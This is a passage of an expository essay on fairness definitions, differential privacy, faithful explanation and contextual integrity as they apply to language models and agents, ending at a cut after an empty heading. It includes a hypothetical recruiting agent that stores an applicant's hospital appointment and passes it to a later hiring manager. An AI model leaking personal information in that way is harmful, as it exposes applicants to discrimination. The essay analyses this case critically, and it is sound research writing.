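# Privacy, fairness and faithful explanation for general-purpose AI models and agents

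## The original definitions and the systems they now have to cover

People who make decisions about others have long been expected to protect privacy, be fair and explain themselves truthfully, and over about two decades computer scientists have turned these expectations into requirements for software. Differential privacy limits what a published result can reveal about any one person. Fairness criteria compare how a program treats different groups or individuals. An explanation is faithful if the reasons it gives for a program's output are the ones that produced it. Researchers defined these ideas for systems with a single job, such as answering statistical queries or scoring loan applications. They now want to apply them to AI models that take on almost any task involving text and can take actions as well as answer questions.

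In most of the fairness literature, the single-job system is a classifier, a program that takes a description of a case and returns a label, or a score that someone converts into a label. A bank's classifier might take an applicant's income, debts and payment history and return "lend" or "refuse". In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) write X for the recorded features, A for a protected attribute such as race or sex, Y for the true outcome (whether the applicant repays) and Ŷ for the prediction. Developers train the classifier on past cases for which they know Y, and can test it on cases of the same kind.

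*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) introduced the term "foundation model" for any model that is trained on broad data and that developers can adapt to a wide range of tasks. Foundation models are also called general-purpose models. Their training is mostly self-supervised, which means that the correct answers come from the data itself, as when a model learns to predict the next word of a text. The leading example at the time was GPT-3, which did a passable job on many tasks that nobody had explicitly trained it to do.

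An agent is a model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools such as email, a calendar or a browser. Definitions vary, and *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) set conditions for inclusion rather than propose another. A product had to work with little oversight (autonomy), break a high-level goal into steps (goal complexity), change its surroundings rather than only converse (environmental interaction) and handle loosely specified instructions across related tasks (generality). In practice, the index looked for at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions, and for write access to a computer. By the end of 2025, thirty products met these conditions and further tests of reach and availability: 12 chat applications with tools, 5 browser agents and 13 enterprise workflow agents, which automate business processes. Nearly all ran on GPT, Claude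 or Gemini, so a flaw in one of those model families can appear in many products.

### Fairness between groups

Suppose an employer receives 100 applications from each of two groups. Fifty applicants in group 1 are qualified, and 20 in group 2. A classifier that makes no errors will select 50 people from group 1 and 20 from group 2.

That outcome violates demographic parity, also called statistical parity, which is the simplest of the group fairness definitions (the family that requires some statistic to be equal across groups). Demographic parity requires equal selection rates:

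Pr[Ŷ = 1 | A = 0] = Pr[Ŷ = 1 | A = 1]

The error-free classifier accepts 50% of group 1 and 20% of group 2. Raising the second rate to 50% requires accepting 30 of the 80 unqualified applicants in group 2, while lowering the first to 20% requires rejecting 30 of the 50 qualified applicants in group 1. Hardt and colleagues criticize parity because it rules out even a perfect predictor whenever the groups differ in Y. They also note that it constrains only the share accepted from each group, so an employer can satisfy it by accepting the 50 qualified people in group 1 and 50 unqualified people from group 2. They add that this can happen without ill will when the developers have little training data on one of the groups.

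Their alternative, equalized odds, makes the comparison among people with the same true outcome:

Pr[Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y] = Pr[Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y], for y = 0 and y = 1

Qualified applicants must have the same chance of selection whichever group they belong to (equal true positive rates), and the same must hold for unqualified applicants (equal false positive rates). A weaker version, equal opportunity, keeps only the condition on qualified applicants. The error-free classifier always meets both conditions, because it accepts every qualified applicant and no unqualified ones. Real classifiers make mistakes, so the table below adds one that accepts 80% of the qualified and 10% of the unqualified applicants in each group.

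| Rule | Selected (group 1 / group 2) | Share of qualified selected | Share of unqualified selected | Share of selected who are qualified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-free classifier | 50 / 20 | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% | 100% / 100% |
| Parity at 50%, qualified first | 50 / 50 | 100% / 100% | 0% / 37.5% | 100% / 40% |
| Equalized odds, with errors | 45 / 24 | 80% / 80% | 10% / 10% | 89% / 67% |

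Equalized odds is only as good as the record of Y. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a city that predicts crime from arrest records. Police make more arrests where they patrol more, and a resident with no arrests may have committed a crime without being caught. Equalizing error rates against such a record does not remove the original unfairness. Demographic parity does not depend on that record, which is one reason to keep it as an option despite the objections.

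The last column of the table bears on calibration, a requirement that a score should mean the same thing in every group. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, define it for scores that estimate a probability. Among the people in group t who receive the score v, a fraction v should turn out to be positive cases:

Pr[Y = 1 | score = v, A = t] = v, for every score v and every group t

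For yes-or-no outputs, Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs*, reduce calibration to equal precision, which means that the same share of selected people is qualified in each group. The third classifier in the table fails this test although it satisfies equalized odds. A manager who interviewed everyone it selected would find that about one in nine people from group 1 and one in three from group 2 were unqualified, and would have a reason to start treating the groups differently.

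Kleinberg and colleagues show that better design can't remove this conflict. They consider calibration alongside two balance conditions: the average score of positive cases should be equal across groups, and so should the average score of negative cases. These balance conditions generalize equal error rates. A score can meet all three conditions only if prediction is perfect or the groups have the same base rate, meaning the same share of positive cases. For example, a program that knows only which group each applicant belongs to could give everyone in group 1 a score of 0.5 and everyone in group 2 a score of 0.2. Those scores are calibrated, but a qualified applicant from group 2 gets less than half the score of a qualified applicant from group 1. Giving all 200 applicants the overall rate of 0.35 meets both balance conditions, but the scores are no longer calibrated because the true rates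 are still 0.5 and 0.2. Allowing small deviations doesn't help much, because a score that nearly meets all three conditions requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates.

The theorem explains a public dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will be arrested again. Julia Angwin and her co-authors reported that it wrongly rated black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. Others replied that its scores were equally well calibrated for both groups. Kleinberg and colleagues read both sides as right about different properties, since the critics had shown a failure of balance and their opponents had shown calibration.

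### Fairness to an individual

Group statistics can come out equal while particular people fare badly. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, had made that complaint about statistical parity some years earlier, and they proposed individual fairness in response: people who are similar for the task should receive similar outcomes. Let M be a procedure that assigns to each person x a probability distribution over outcomes. Let d(x, y) measure how different two people are for the purposes of the task, and let D measure how different two distributions are. Then for every pair of people

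D(Mx, My) ≤ d(x, y)

The distance between two people's outcomes may be at most the distance between the two people. One measure of the distance between outcomes is total variation distance, which for a yes-or-no outcome is the difference between the two probabilities of a yes. Under this measure, if two applicants are 0.1 apart and one has a 70% chance of an interview, the other must have between 60% and 80%. A hard cut-off breaks the rule because it gives a certain yes to someone just above the line and a certain no to someone just below, so the procedure has to be random.

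A lottery with equal odds for everybody trivially satisfies the inequality, so "Fairness Through Awareness" looks for the procedure that loses the least usefulness while respecting the constraint, and shows that a linear program can find it. The paper proposes that the similarity metric d be specific to the task, public and open to revision, and suggests that a regulator might impose it or a civil rights organization might propose it. It acknowledges that justifying access to such a metric is among the most challenging aspects of the framework. Hardt, who co-wrote that paper, and his colleagues chose equalized odds in a later paper partly to avoid having to supply a metric.

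Kusner and colleagues replace the comparison between two people with a comparison between a person and the same person in a different life. A prediction is counterfactually fair if it would have had the same distribution had the person belonged to another group. With Ŷ(A←a) for the prediction when the protected attribute takes the value a, the condition is

Pr[Ŷ(A←a) = y | X = x, A = a] = Pr[Ŷ(A←a′) = y | X = x, A = a]

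for every outcome y and every value a′ that the attribute can take. Computing the right-hand side requires a causal model, which consists of the observed variables, some unobserved background variables, and an equation that fixes each observed variable from its causes. An analyst first infers the person's background variables from what is on record, then sets the protected attribute to the other value, and finally recomputes everything that depends on it, including the prediction. Merely editing the word "female" to "male" on a form would miss the changes downstream, in schooling or job history for instance.

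"Counterfactual Fairness" uses a causal model of car insurance to show that "fairness through unawareness", the policy of leaving out the protected attribute, can itself create unfairness. In its example, aggressive driving causes both accidents and a preference for red cars, but the insurer cannot observe it. Members of one race are also more likely to prefer red cars, but they have no more accidents than anyone else. An insurer that sets prices by colour alone therefore overcharges them, even though it doesn't use race. In a linear model, adding race as an input removes the unfairness, because the regression can then correct for the part of the colour preference that is unrelated to driving.

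Counterfactual fairness can also rule out the error-free classifier from the hiring example. If group 2 has fewer qualified applicants because membership of that group led to worse schooling, then qualification is itself an effect of the protected attribute, and a prediction that tracks it exactly would have been different had the applicant belonged to the other group. Hardt and colleagues think that a predictor which reproduces the actual outcome can hardly count as discriminatory. The disagreement is over whether the decision-maker has to make up for an earlier injustice, which no statistic can settle. Hardt and colleagues prove a similar limit on their own approach. Situations with different causal structures, which people might judge differently, can produce exactly the same joint statistics of Y, A and Ŷ, so no test based on those statistics can tell them apart. The causal approach avoids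 that limit but requires assuming a causal model, and two analysts may well choose different ones.

### Differential privacy

The inequality behind individual fairness closely resembles the one behind differential privacy. *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2014) describes the kind of attack that differential privacy is meant to prevent. Someone asks a medical database how many people in it have the sickle cell trait, and then how many people not named X have it. Each answer is a total over many people, but the difference between them reveals whether X has the trait. Removing names from the data does not solve the problem. Researchers identified Netflix subscribers in supposedly anonymous viewing records by matching the records against public film ratings.

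Differential privacy is a property of the procedure that answers the questions. A trusted curator holds the database and releases only the outputs of a randomized procedure M. For any two databases D and D′ that differ by one record, and any set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

A smaller ε gives a stricter guarantee. With δ at zero, the presence of one person's record can make an output at most about 10% more likely when ε is 0.1, and at most about 2.7 times as likely when ε is 1. The term δ allows for rare failures and must be much smaller than one divided by the number of records. If it were around that value, a curator could publish a few people's records in full and still comply.

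Randomized response, a survey technique, illustrates the guarantee. An interviewer asks whether the respondent has done something illegal, and the respondent tosses a coin. If it lands tails, the respondent answers truthfully. If it lands heads, the respondent tosses again and says yes for heads and no for tails, whatever the truth. A person who has done it says yes with probability 3/4, and a person who has not says yes with probability 1/4. The ratio is 3, so ε = ln 3, or about 1.1, and δ is zero. A yes does not prove that the respondent broke the law, but the interviewer can still estimate the true share of offenders by doubling the share of yes answers and subtracting one half.

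To publish a count, the curator can add random noise with a typical size of 1/ε. At ε = 0.1, the published count of applicants who had declared a disability would be off by ten on average, which is a large error in a pool of 200 but negligible in a national census. The values of ε add up under composition (the combined use of several procedures), so two releases at ε = 0.1 together give a weaker guarantee of ε = 0.2.

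Differential privacy promises something narrower than what people usually mean by "privacy". If a study finds that smoking causes cancer, a smoker's insurance premium may rise. This doesn't violate differential privacy, since the study would have reached the same finding without that smoker's data. The guarantee also depends on what counts as one record. Dwork and Roth note that a film recommendation service could protect each rating or each user's entire history, which are very different guarantees. In *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?*, Brown, Lee and colleagues (2022) point out that differential privacy relies on records having clear borders and corresponding to individual pieces of private information. They start from contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory that privacy means information flows according to the norms of its context. Differential privacy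 has done well at what it was designed to do. NIST, the US standards institute, calls it a relatively mature technology and says large technology companies and the Census Bureau use it.

Dwork and colleagues showed that differential privacy with δ = 0 is a special case of their fairness condition, D(Mx, My) ≤ d(x, y), where d is the distance between two people and D is the distance between their output distributions. The condition becomes the privacy guarantee when x and y are databases instead of people, d is ε times the number of records on which they differ, and D is the largest logarithm of the ratio between the two distributions' probabilities.

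### Faithful explanation

Explanation has no formula of comparable standing. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), the usual reference, distinguishes two qualities that earlier work had often treated as one. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the reasoning process that led to the model's output. The paper gives the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation for it. If the explanation is convincing but unfaithful, the judge relies on reasons that played no part in the prediction, which may be worse than having no explanation.

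Asking people whether an explanation looks right measures its plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that anyone able to judge whether it matched the model's workings would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Even if an explanation helps users make better decisions, that doesn't show it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights have no connection with how the model reached its answer.

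Researchers had no formal definition of faithfulness and relied on a collection of tests. Jacovi and Goldberg found three assumptions behind these tests. The model assumption is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way, so a method that explains two such models differently is unfaithful. The prediction assumption is that similar decisions on similar inputs should have similar explanations. The linearity assumption is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that the parts contribute independently. It is the basis for erasure tests, in which the experimenter deletes the words listed as decisive in the explanation and checks whether the output changes. All three assumptions have exceptions, and a determined critic can nearly always find a counterexample to any method. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore called for degrees of faithfulness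 for a given model, task or region of inputs, instead of classifying methods as faithful or unfaithful.

Their characterization is still in use. In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) apply it to the chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before its answer. However, they measure faithfulness through simulatability, or how much an explanation helps an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs.

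### What the definitions take for granted

Anthis and colleagues, who argue that general-purpose language models cannot be made fair in the classical senses, observe that researchers have applied the fairness frameworks mainly to structured data and specific uses, such as predicting loan default. These settings have one task and a defined population, and someone eventually learns the true outcomes. Every case has the same input fields, and every person gets one output. The audience is also known, such as a loan officer reading a score or a judge reading an explanation. No definition needs all of these features, and the definitions differ in what they need more than their shared vocabulary suggests.

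| Definition | Task | People and outcomes | Input | Output | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | One decision | Group labels | Any | One per person | Not needed |
| Equalized odds | One decision | Group labels and true outcomes | Any | One per person | Not needed |
| Calibration | One prediction | Group labels and true outcomes | Any | One score per person | Someone who acts on the score |
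| Individual fairness | One task with its own metric | Distances between people | Whatever the metric compares | One distribution over outcomes per person | Not needed |
| Counterfactual fairness | One prediction | Protected attributes; true outcomes for training | Named variables in a causal model | One prediction per person | Not needed |
| Differential privacy | Any | No outcomes; an agreed unit of record | A database of records | Any, with every release counted | Any, including hostile readers |
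| Faithfulness | One model decision at a time | Not needed | Parts that a tester can remove or vary | One decision and its explanation | Needed for plausibility and simulatability |

Counterfactual fairness requires the most detailed input, because each variable must have a place in the causal model. Equalized odds and calibration don't use the input and consider only the outcomes. Differential privacy differs from the others in how it treats the audience. Its definition deliberately leaves out the reader so that the guarantee holds against any reader with any outside information.

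### A recruiting assistant

An invented but ordinary example is an enterprise workflow agent that helps a company hire. It can read and send email from the recruitment mailbox, open files on a shared drive and use a persistent memory, which keeps information about people from one conversation for use in later ones. The 200 applicants from the earlier example have applied for a job. The agent reads their CVs and cover letters, searches for earlier correspondence, draws up a shortlist of ten and sends the hiring manager a paragraph on each. It also answers applicants' questions and explains the shortlist to anyone entitled to ask.

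One of the applicants, Ines, writes to move her interview because she has a hospital appointment that day. She may think a person will read the message, since most of the products that Staufer and colleagues examined do not disclose by default that they are AI. The assistant needs the date to reschedule, but not the reason. The reason is now in the mailbox, though, and perhaps in the persistent memory. It will still be there next year when Ines applies to another department and a different manager asks for a summary of the company's dealings with her.

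The shortlist is a yes or no for each applicant, like the classifier's output, but the paragraphs sent to the manager are not. *Fairness Definitions in Language Models Explained* (Doan, Chu and colleagues, 2024) recounts an experiment in which ChatGPT wrote letters of recommendation for invented people. The letters described "Kelly" as warm and amiable, and "Joseph" as a natural leader and role model. Even if two such applicants both reached the shortlist, the manager would meet them with different expectations.

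Ines does not make the list. The assistant tells the manager that the ten chosen candidates have more experience running projects. That may be the reason, and an erasure test could give some evidence by deleting the project work from the ten CVs and repeating the screening to see who is still chosen. But the assistant took many steps, including choosing which files to open and drawing on notes from earlier conversations, and any of them could have affected the result. Ines may also ask for the reasons, and so may an auditor a year later, each wanting a different level of detail about the same run.

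## Privacy as protection of records in training data

Language models memorize some of their training text, and people who query a model can sometimes extract it. Brown and colleagues describe an attack in which researchers recovered a person's full name, address and phone number from GPT-2, a 2019 model. *Mitigating Private Data Leakage in LLMs with Whiteout* (2026) found that newer models still leak personal data and are especially prone to reveal birthdays, email addresses and home addresses.

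Developers' two main defences are data sanitization, which removes private information from the text before training, and differential privacy, which limits how much the model can learn from any one record. Brown and colleagues argue that neither can fully protect privacy in a language model, because private information doesn't divide into the same units of text that these methods handle.

### Why a secret is not a record

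Under their demanding standard, a model preserves privacy only if it reveals private information in the right contexts and to the right people. To enforce this standard, a developer would have to know what each secret consists of, who already knows it and where they may repeat it.

Private facts have no fixed format, which makes them hard to detect automatically. A program can find a social security number written as nine digits, but it may well miss one that begins "the first 2 digits are two two". It is even less likely to catch "Did you hear she's getting a divorce?", which names nobody.

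Private facts also have no clear boundaries. If a woman's divorce is private, a question about custody of her children probably is too, and a later remark that she is single may be as well.

Many secrets also belong to more than one person, or to someone who did not write them down. Researchers use the emails of the energy company Enron as a dataset. In one of them, an employee gives a colleague the social security number of his wife, who did not work at Enron, to arrange insurance.

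The number of people who know a secret is a poor guide to how sensitive it is. More than 300 journalists discussed the Panama Papers, a leak of documents about shell companies, for over a year before publishing anything.

If this is right, no unit of text reliably contains one whole secret, whether the unit is a sentence, a document or everything one person wrote. In an example from Brown and colleagues, Alice texts her friend Bob that she is getting divorced. Bob replies with a question about custody and, in a separate conversation, tells Charlie the news. If a developer deletes every message Alice wrote, Bob's reply still reveals the divorce, and his message to Charlie states it outright. Deleting the whole conversation between Alice and Bob still leaves the message to Charlie, which is in a conversation Alice never took part in.

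Differential privacy has the same problem even if it protects everything Alice wrote. It guarantees that the model will be much like one trained without her messages. But that other model would still have been trained on Bob's messages, so it might also reveal the divorce.

### Removing secrets before training

Sanitization tools match set patterns or use classifiers trained on human-labelled examples. Brown and colleagues accept that these tools work for well-defined items such as identity numbers. But they object that the evidence that something is private often lies outside the text and can change after the tool has run.

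In *Provably Confidential Language Modelling*, Zhao, Li and Wang (2022) tried to protect the secret instead of the record. They define a secret as confidential if the trained model is nearly indistinguishable from one trained on the same text with the secret masked. Their method deletes repeated sentences and masks whatever a detector flags. It then trains normally on the sentences that a stricter detector does not flag, and with differential privacy on the rest.

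The first detector need not be perfect. If it misses a fraction γ of secrets, the guarantee for a randomly drawn secret improves from ε to ln(1 + γ(e^ε − 1)). For example, if ε = 1 and the detector misses one secret in ten, the guarantee improves from 1 to about 0.16. This helps protect phone numbers and passwords. However, the definition treats a secret as an unbroken run of words that a tool can label, and Bob's question about custody hardly fits that definition. Deleting repeated sentences doesn't help Alice either, because Bob's two messages are worded differently.

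### The same fact in several records

The guarantee of differential privacy holds whatever a record contains, so it does not depend on finding secrets or on secrets having a fixed format. The guarantee weakens when several records contain the same fact.

If pure differential privacy (where δ = 0) protects each record at ε, it protects a fact that appears in k records only at kε. For example, with ε = 1, removing one record changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most e, or about 2.7. If five records mention Alice's divorce, removing all five can change that probability by a factor of up to e⁵, or about 148, because each removal allows another factor of e. The divorce is therefore protected only at ε = 5.

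For the last column below, we assume that a model trained without any of these records would output the fact once in a thousand answers to a given question.

| Records containing the fact | ε for the fact | Largest change in probability | Highest possible chance of stating it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.7 times | 0.27% |
| 2 | 2 | 7.4 times | 0.74% |
| 5 | 5 | 148 times | 14.8% |
| 7 | 7 | 1,097 times | Practically no limit |

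These are upper bounds, and Brown and colleagues acknowledge that models usually leak less than the bounds allow. But the main reason to prefer differential privacy to a heuristic is its proof, which guarantees almost no protection for the seventh record.

In ordinary statistics, weaker protection for repeated information is desirable, because researchers want to publish findings that show up in thousands of patients' records. But differential privacy does not distinguish that kind of repetition from five messages about one woman's divorce.

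### Choosing whom to protect

A larger unit of protection covers some of the repetition. User-level privacy, unlike what NIST calls "event-level privacy", treats all of Alice's messages as one unit, so she can mention her divorce in fifty of them without weakening her guarantee. Brown and colleagues regard user-level privacy as the intended reading of the original definition.

In ordinary training, a program takes a batch of examples, computes a gradient for each one (the change to the model that would make it predict that example better) and applies the average. The standard private method, DP-SGD, shrinks any gradient above a set size and adds random noise to the average. Protecting all of a user's examples together is harder than protecting each example separately. To do it, developers also cap the number of examples from each person, then either add more noise or build each batch from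 randomly chosen users instead of randomly chosen examples.

Ganesh and Charles (2025), in *Fine-tuning LLMs with user-level differential privacy*, report that the first option needs far less noise than earlier analyses implied, because ε grows almost in proportion to the cap, not exponentially. They tested both options by fine-tuning (further training on new data) an existing model with 350 million parameters. Both options produced a better model than the original.

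Ganesh, McKenna and colleagues (2025), in *It's My Data Too*, come closest to solving Alice's problem. They observe that an email can contain its recipients' secrets. If Alice writes to Bob that she hopes he is recovering well from surgery, the secret is Bob's. They therefore count each email as belonging to its sender and all its recipients. The trained model must then be nearly the same even if the text of every email a person sent or received were replaced. To achieve this, they select a set of emails in which no person appears more than a fixed number of times. Finding the largest such set is computationally intractable in general, so they use a simple greedy procedure.

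This would cover Alice's own messages and Bob's reply, but not what Bob wrote to Charlie. The definition lets whoever holds the data decide which emails belong to whom, so in principle that message could also count as Alice's. But someone would first have to recognize that it was about her, which brings back the problem of detection. Most web text also has no list of senders and recipients to start from.

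### Language models trained with differential privacy

When Google released VaultGemma in September 2025, it was the largest open model trained from scratch with differential privacy. It has one billion parameters, which is small for a language model. According to the technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), the guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words).

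Google split long documents across several sequences and packed short ones together, so a sequence does not correspond to a single document or person. Some documents also entered the training mixture more than once, up to seven times, and each copy counts as a separate unit. By the rule above, a fact that appears in seven sequences is protected only at ε = 14, where the permitted ratio exceeds a million.

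In Google's announcement of VaultGemma, Sinha and McKenna (2025) acknowledge that although the model essentially does not learn a fact that occurs in a single sequence, it can generally provide one that occurs in many. They add that user-level protection would be better wherever the data map clearly to users.

Google gave VaultGemma 50-token openings from about a million training samples and checked whether it continued with the next 50 tokens. It detected no memorization, whereas every earlier Gemma model had shown some. In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi tested VaultGemma on passages chosen because they occur at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of text. It completed 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.7% for Llama 3.2 1B, a model of the same size trained without differential privacy. Many of these passages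 may not be private, and their frequency in Google's own data is unknown. Still, VaultGemma reproduced text of a kind that tends to be repeated, for which its privacy guarantee is weakest.

Private training greatly reduces the model's quality. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, VaultGemma scores 11.2 and the non-private Gemma 3 1B scores 39.8. On HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage, the scores are 39.1 and 61.0. Google compares VaultGemma's overall usefulness to that of non-private models from about five years earlier.

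In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) had models write encyclopedia articles and used an automated checker to compare the claims with Wikipedia. On science topics, the checker accepted 39.5% of claims from the privately trained VaultGemma and 50.4% of those from Gemma 3. When a privately trained model has failed to learn a fact, it often writes something false instead of leaving the fact out.

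Ramesh and colleagues also trained the older GPT-2 on invented facts, in 15 passes over the data. Without added noise, the model learned facts that occurred once per pass. With noise at ε = 30, it needed 60 repetitions per pass, and at ε = 13 it learned none even with 60. If each repetition counts as a record, the formal bound for so many copies is meaningless, so the noise in this small experiment gave more protection than the bound guarantees. However, it blocked harmless facts along with any private ones. VaultGemma's performance on repeated passages suggests that developers should not rely on this extra protection in a large training run.

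A less demanding option is to use differential privacy only when fine-tuning on sensitive data, the subject of a 2026 Google talk by McKenna, Andrew and colleagues, *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*. The VaultGemma report warns that this leaves everything the model memorized earlier unprotected. Differential privacy can also reduce the gain from fine-tuning. When Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned a model on articles about recent AI products, the share of accepted claims rose from 32.9% to 37.7% without differential privacy, but only to 33.8% at ε = 16, and it did not rise at ε = 8.

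### Information supplied during use

All these guarantees concern the text a model was trained on. A model whose training data contained nothing about any private person could still, when used in the recruiting assistant, read Ines's email about her hospital appointment and mention it to next year's hiring manager. *PrivDrift* (2026) accordingly distinguishes private information stored in a model's parameters from private information that a user supplies in the current conversation.

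*Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) studies whether an observer can tell from a model's answer that its input included a particular memory the provider had stored about the user, such as a pregnancy. An answer may reveal this even if it never mentions the pregnancy. No value of ε in training limits this leak, because it doesn't pass through the training data.

*Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) distinguishes five kinds of privacy incident, one of which is the reproduction of training data. The others include agents that pass on what they have read and providers that expose stored chats. Of 1,322 papers on privacy from leading conferences between 2016 and 2025, 92% dealt with memorization or with cryptographic protection of chats.

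Information collected while people use a model can also end up in training data. *Data Privacy and Foundation Models* (King and Saade, 2026) reports that six major American developers train on customers' chats by default, and that at least two leading chatbots offer no way to opt out.

### Training only on text meant for the public

Brown and colleagues conclude that developers should train language models only on text that its authors intended for the public. This avoids having to find secrets in private messages or rely on consent, which they think users are mostly unable to give. Someone who agrees to share their messages also exposes the people they talk to, and cannot consent on their behalf.

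"Intended for the public" is much narrower than "publicly accessible". Brown and colleagues give the examples of leaked emails, posts made public by accident and addresses published to harass people. King and Saade give the example of MegaFace, a database of over four million facial images built partly from old photographs on Flickr. In 2019 reporters traced pictures of children in the database to the people who had posted them, many of whom were parents. None of these people had known about the database.

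The proposal therefore requires someone to judge what authors intended, and Brown and colleagues argue that such judgments often depend on facts outside the text. They are easier to make for whole sources than for sentences, since a developer can include statutes and encyclopedias and leave out forums. But a memoir is meant for the public even though the author's former husband may never have agreed to appear in it. The restriction would also leave developers with less text to train on. By some accounts, King and Saade note, developers have already used up the available English text from public sources, and only part of that was intended for everyone.

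Training only on public text is a sound rule for choosing data, and it works well with differential privacy. Careful selection of sources keeps out most private conversations, including those that repeat a secret many times, while differential privacy limits the damage from a secret that still appears once in the data. Brown and colleagues go too far in calling public text the only truly privacy-preserving solution, since a model trained on nothing else can still misuse what people tell it.

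They do suggest handling private text by adapting a publicly trained model to one user's data, on that user's own device, and letting nobody else use the adapted model. That might suit a program that completes someone's sentences, but the recruiting assistant reads messages from 200 applicants and reports to several managers. For Ines, the question is which of them should learn about her appointment.

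## Privacy as appropriate flow of information

Contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, is a way to decide which managers should learn about Ines's appointment. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, summarizes it in four theses. Privacy is the appropriate flow of personal information. A flow is appropriate if it conforms to the norms of its context. A complete norm specifies five features of the flow. Finally, the norms are open to ethical criticism.

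On Nissenbaum's account, patients lose no privacy when they describe their symptoms to a doctor, because doctors need that information and patients expect them to have it. Tenants also lose none when they show a building's owner proof of their finances. Someone who equates privacy with secrecy would have to say that both groups lose some.

### Contexts, norms and the five parameters

A context is a sphere of social life, such as healthcare, education or employment. It has its own roles, activities and norms, but Nissenbaum thinks its purposes and values define it. Some norms are laws and others are unspoken, like the norm against asking colleagues about their salaries.

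In 2012 the White House proposed that companies should use personal data in ways consistent with the context in which consumers had provided it. Nissenbaum (2015), in *Respecting Context to Protect Privacy*, found that commentators variously took "context" to mean the technical platform, the industry or the company's business model. If the business model is the context, a company can change the norms by changing its business. The vendor of the recruiting assistant could likewise change the norms by changing its product if "workplace software" counted as a context. The assistant's context is hiring, whose norms are much older than the product.

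A norm about information specifies the sender, the recipient, the subject, the type of information and the transmission principle, which is the condition under which the information flows. In Nissenbaum's example, a mortgage applicant signs a waiver that lets the bank see their credit report. The credit bureau is the sender, the bank is the recipient, the applicant is the subject, the contents of the report are the information type and the signed waiver is the transmission principle.

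Consent is only one transmission principle. Information can also be shared in confidence, under a legal requirement, for money, or on the understanding that both sides will share. Nissenbaum rejects the common view that privacy is control over one's own information, because control is only one possible transmission principle, and the transmission principle is only one parameter of an information flow.

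### One message with five changes

Suppose the recruiting assistant writes to the hiring manager, "Ines has a hospital appointment on Tuesday, so we need to move her interview." In the table, each row after the first changes one parameter of this message and keeps the other four the same. The verdicts assume an ordinary norm of hiring, that the people who choose between applicants do not learn about an applicant's health unless the applicant wants them to.

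| Parameter changed | Original value | New value | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | Inappropriate |
| Sender | The assistant | Ines | Appropriate, because she may tell the manager herself |
| Recipient | The hiring manager | The colleague who arranges support for applicants with medical needs | Appropriate, because the job requires it |
| Subject | Ines | The manager, whose own appointment clashes with the interview | Appropriate, because the manager already knows |
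| Information type | A hospital appointment | Being unavailable on Tuesday | Appropriate, because the manager needs only this |
| Transmission principle | To rearrange an interview | At Ines's request | Appropriate, because she chose to explain |

Five of the six messages mention a hospital appointment, but only one of those five is inappropriate. A filter that blocked every reference to health would also block the four harmless ones.

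The table also shows why a description needs all five parameters. If a manager heard about a hospital appointment, nobody can judge whether that was appropriate without knowing whose appointment it was, who passed the information on and why. Nissenbaum reports that two large surveys support the view that different people may interpret a description differently when it leaves out a parameter.

### Judging a flow that breaks a norm

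If breaking a norm were always wrong, contextual integrity would oppose every useful innovation. Nissenbaum instead gives established norms the benefit of the doubt and then compares the old flow with the new one at three levels:

1. the interests of the people affected, including who gains and who loses
2. ethical and political values, such as fairness and autonomy
3. the purposes and values of the context itself

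The third level distinguishes the theory from ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Patients who fear that their records will reach employers may lie to their doctors or stay away, which harms their own health and perhaps other people's. Medical confidentiality therefore serves the purposes of healthcare as well as the interests of patients. The same reasoning can count against a patient's wishes, for example when doctors report an infectious disease to the health authorities.

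The assistant's persistent memory creates a flow of this kind. A human coordinator would probably have moved Ines's interview and forgotten the reason. The assistant keeps the reason and puts it in a summary for another manager a year later. The old norm is clearly better than this new flow. At the first level, the manager gains a little background and Ines risks looking unreliable. At the second, applicants who have been ill are put at a disadvantage by something unrelated to the job. At the third, applicants who know about the memory will hide their reasons or miss medical appointments, and the company will make worse hiring decisions if it mistakes illness for lack of commitment.

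A new flow of information can also be better than the established one. Many employers tell rejected applicants almost nothing about how they were assessed. An assistant that sent applicants the notes about them would break with that practice, but it would let them correct mistakes, which would help the company hire on accurate information.

Critics can object that norms often become established because they suit powerful people. Nissenbaum accepts that this may be so and hopes the three-level analysis will expose such cases. *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, however, argues that in court the theory's complexity favours corporations, which have more money and experience than the individuals who sue them. This objection also applies to the recruiting assistant if the company that wants the summaries also carries out the analysis.

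### What researchers measure instead

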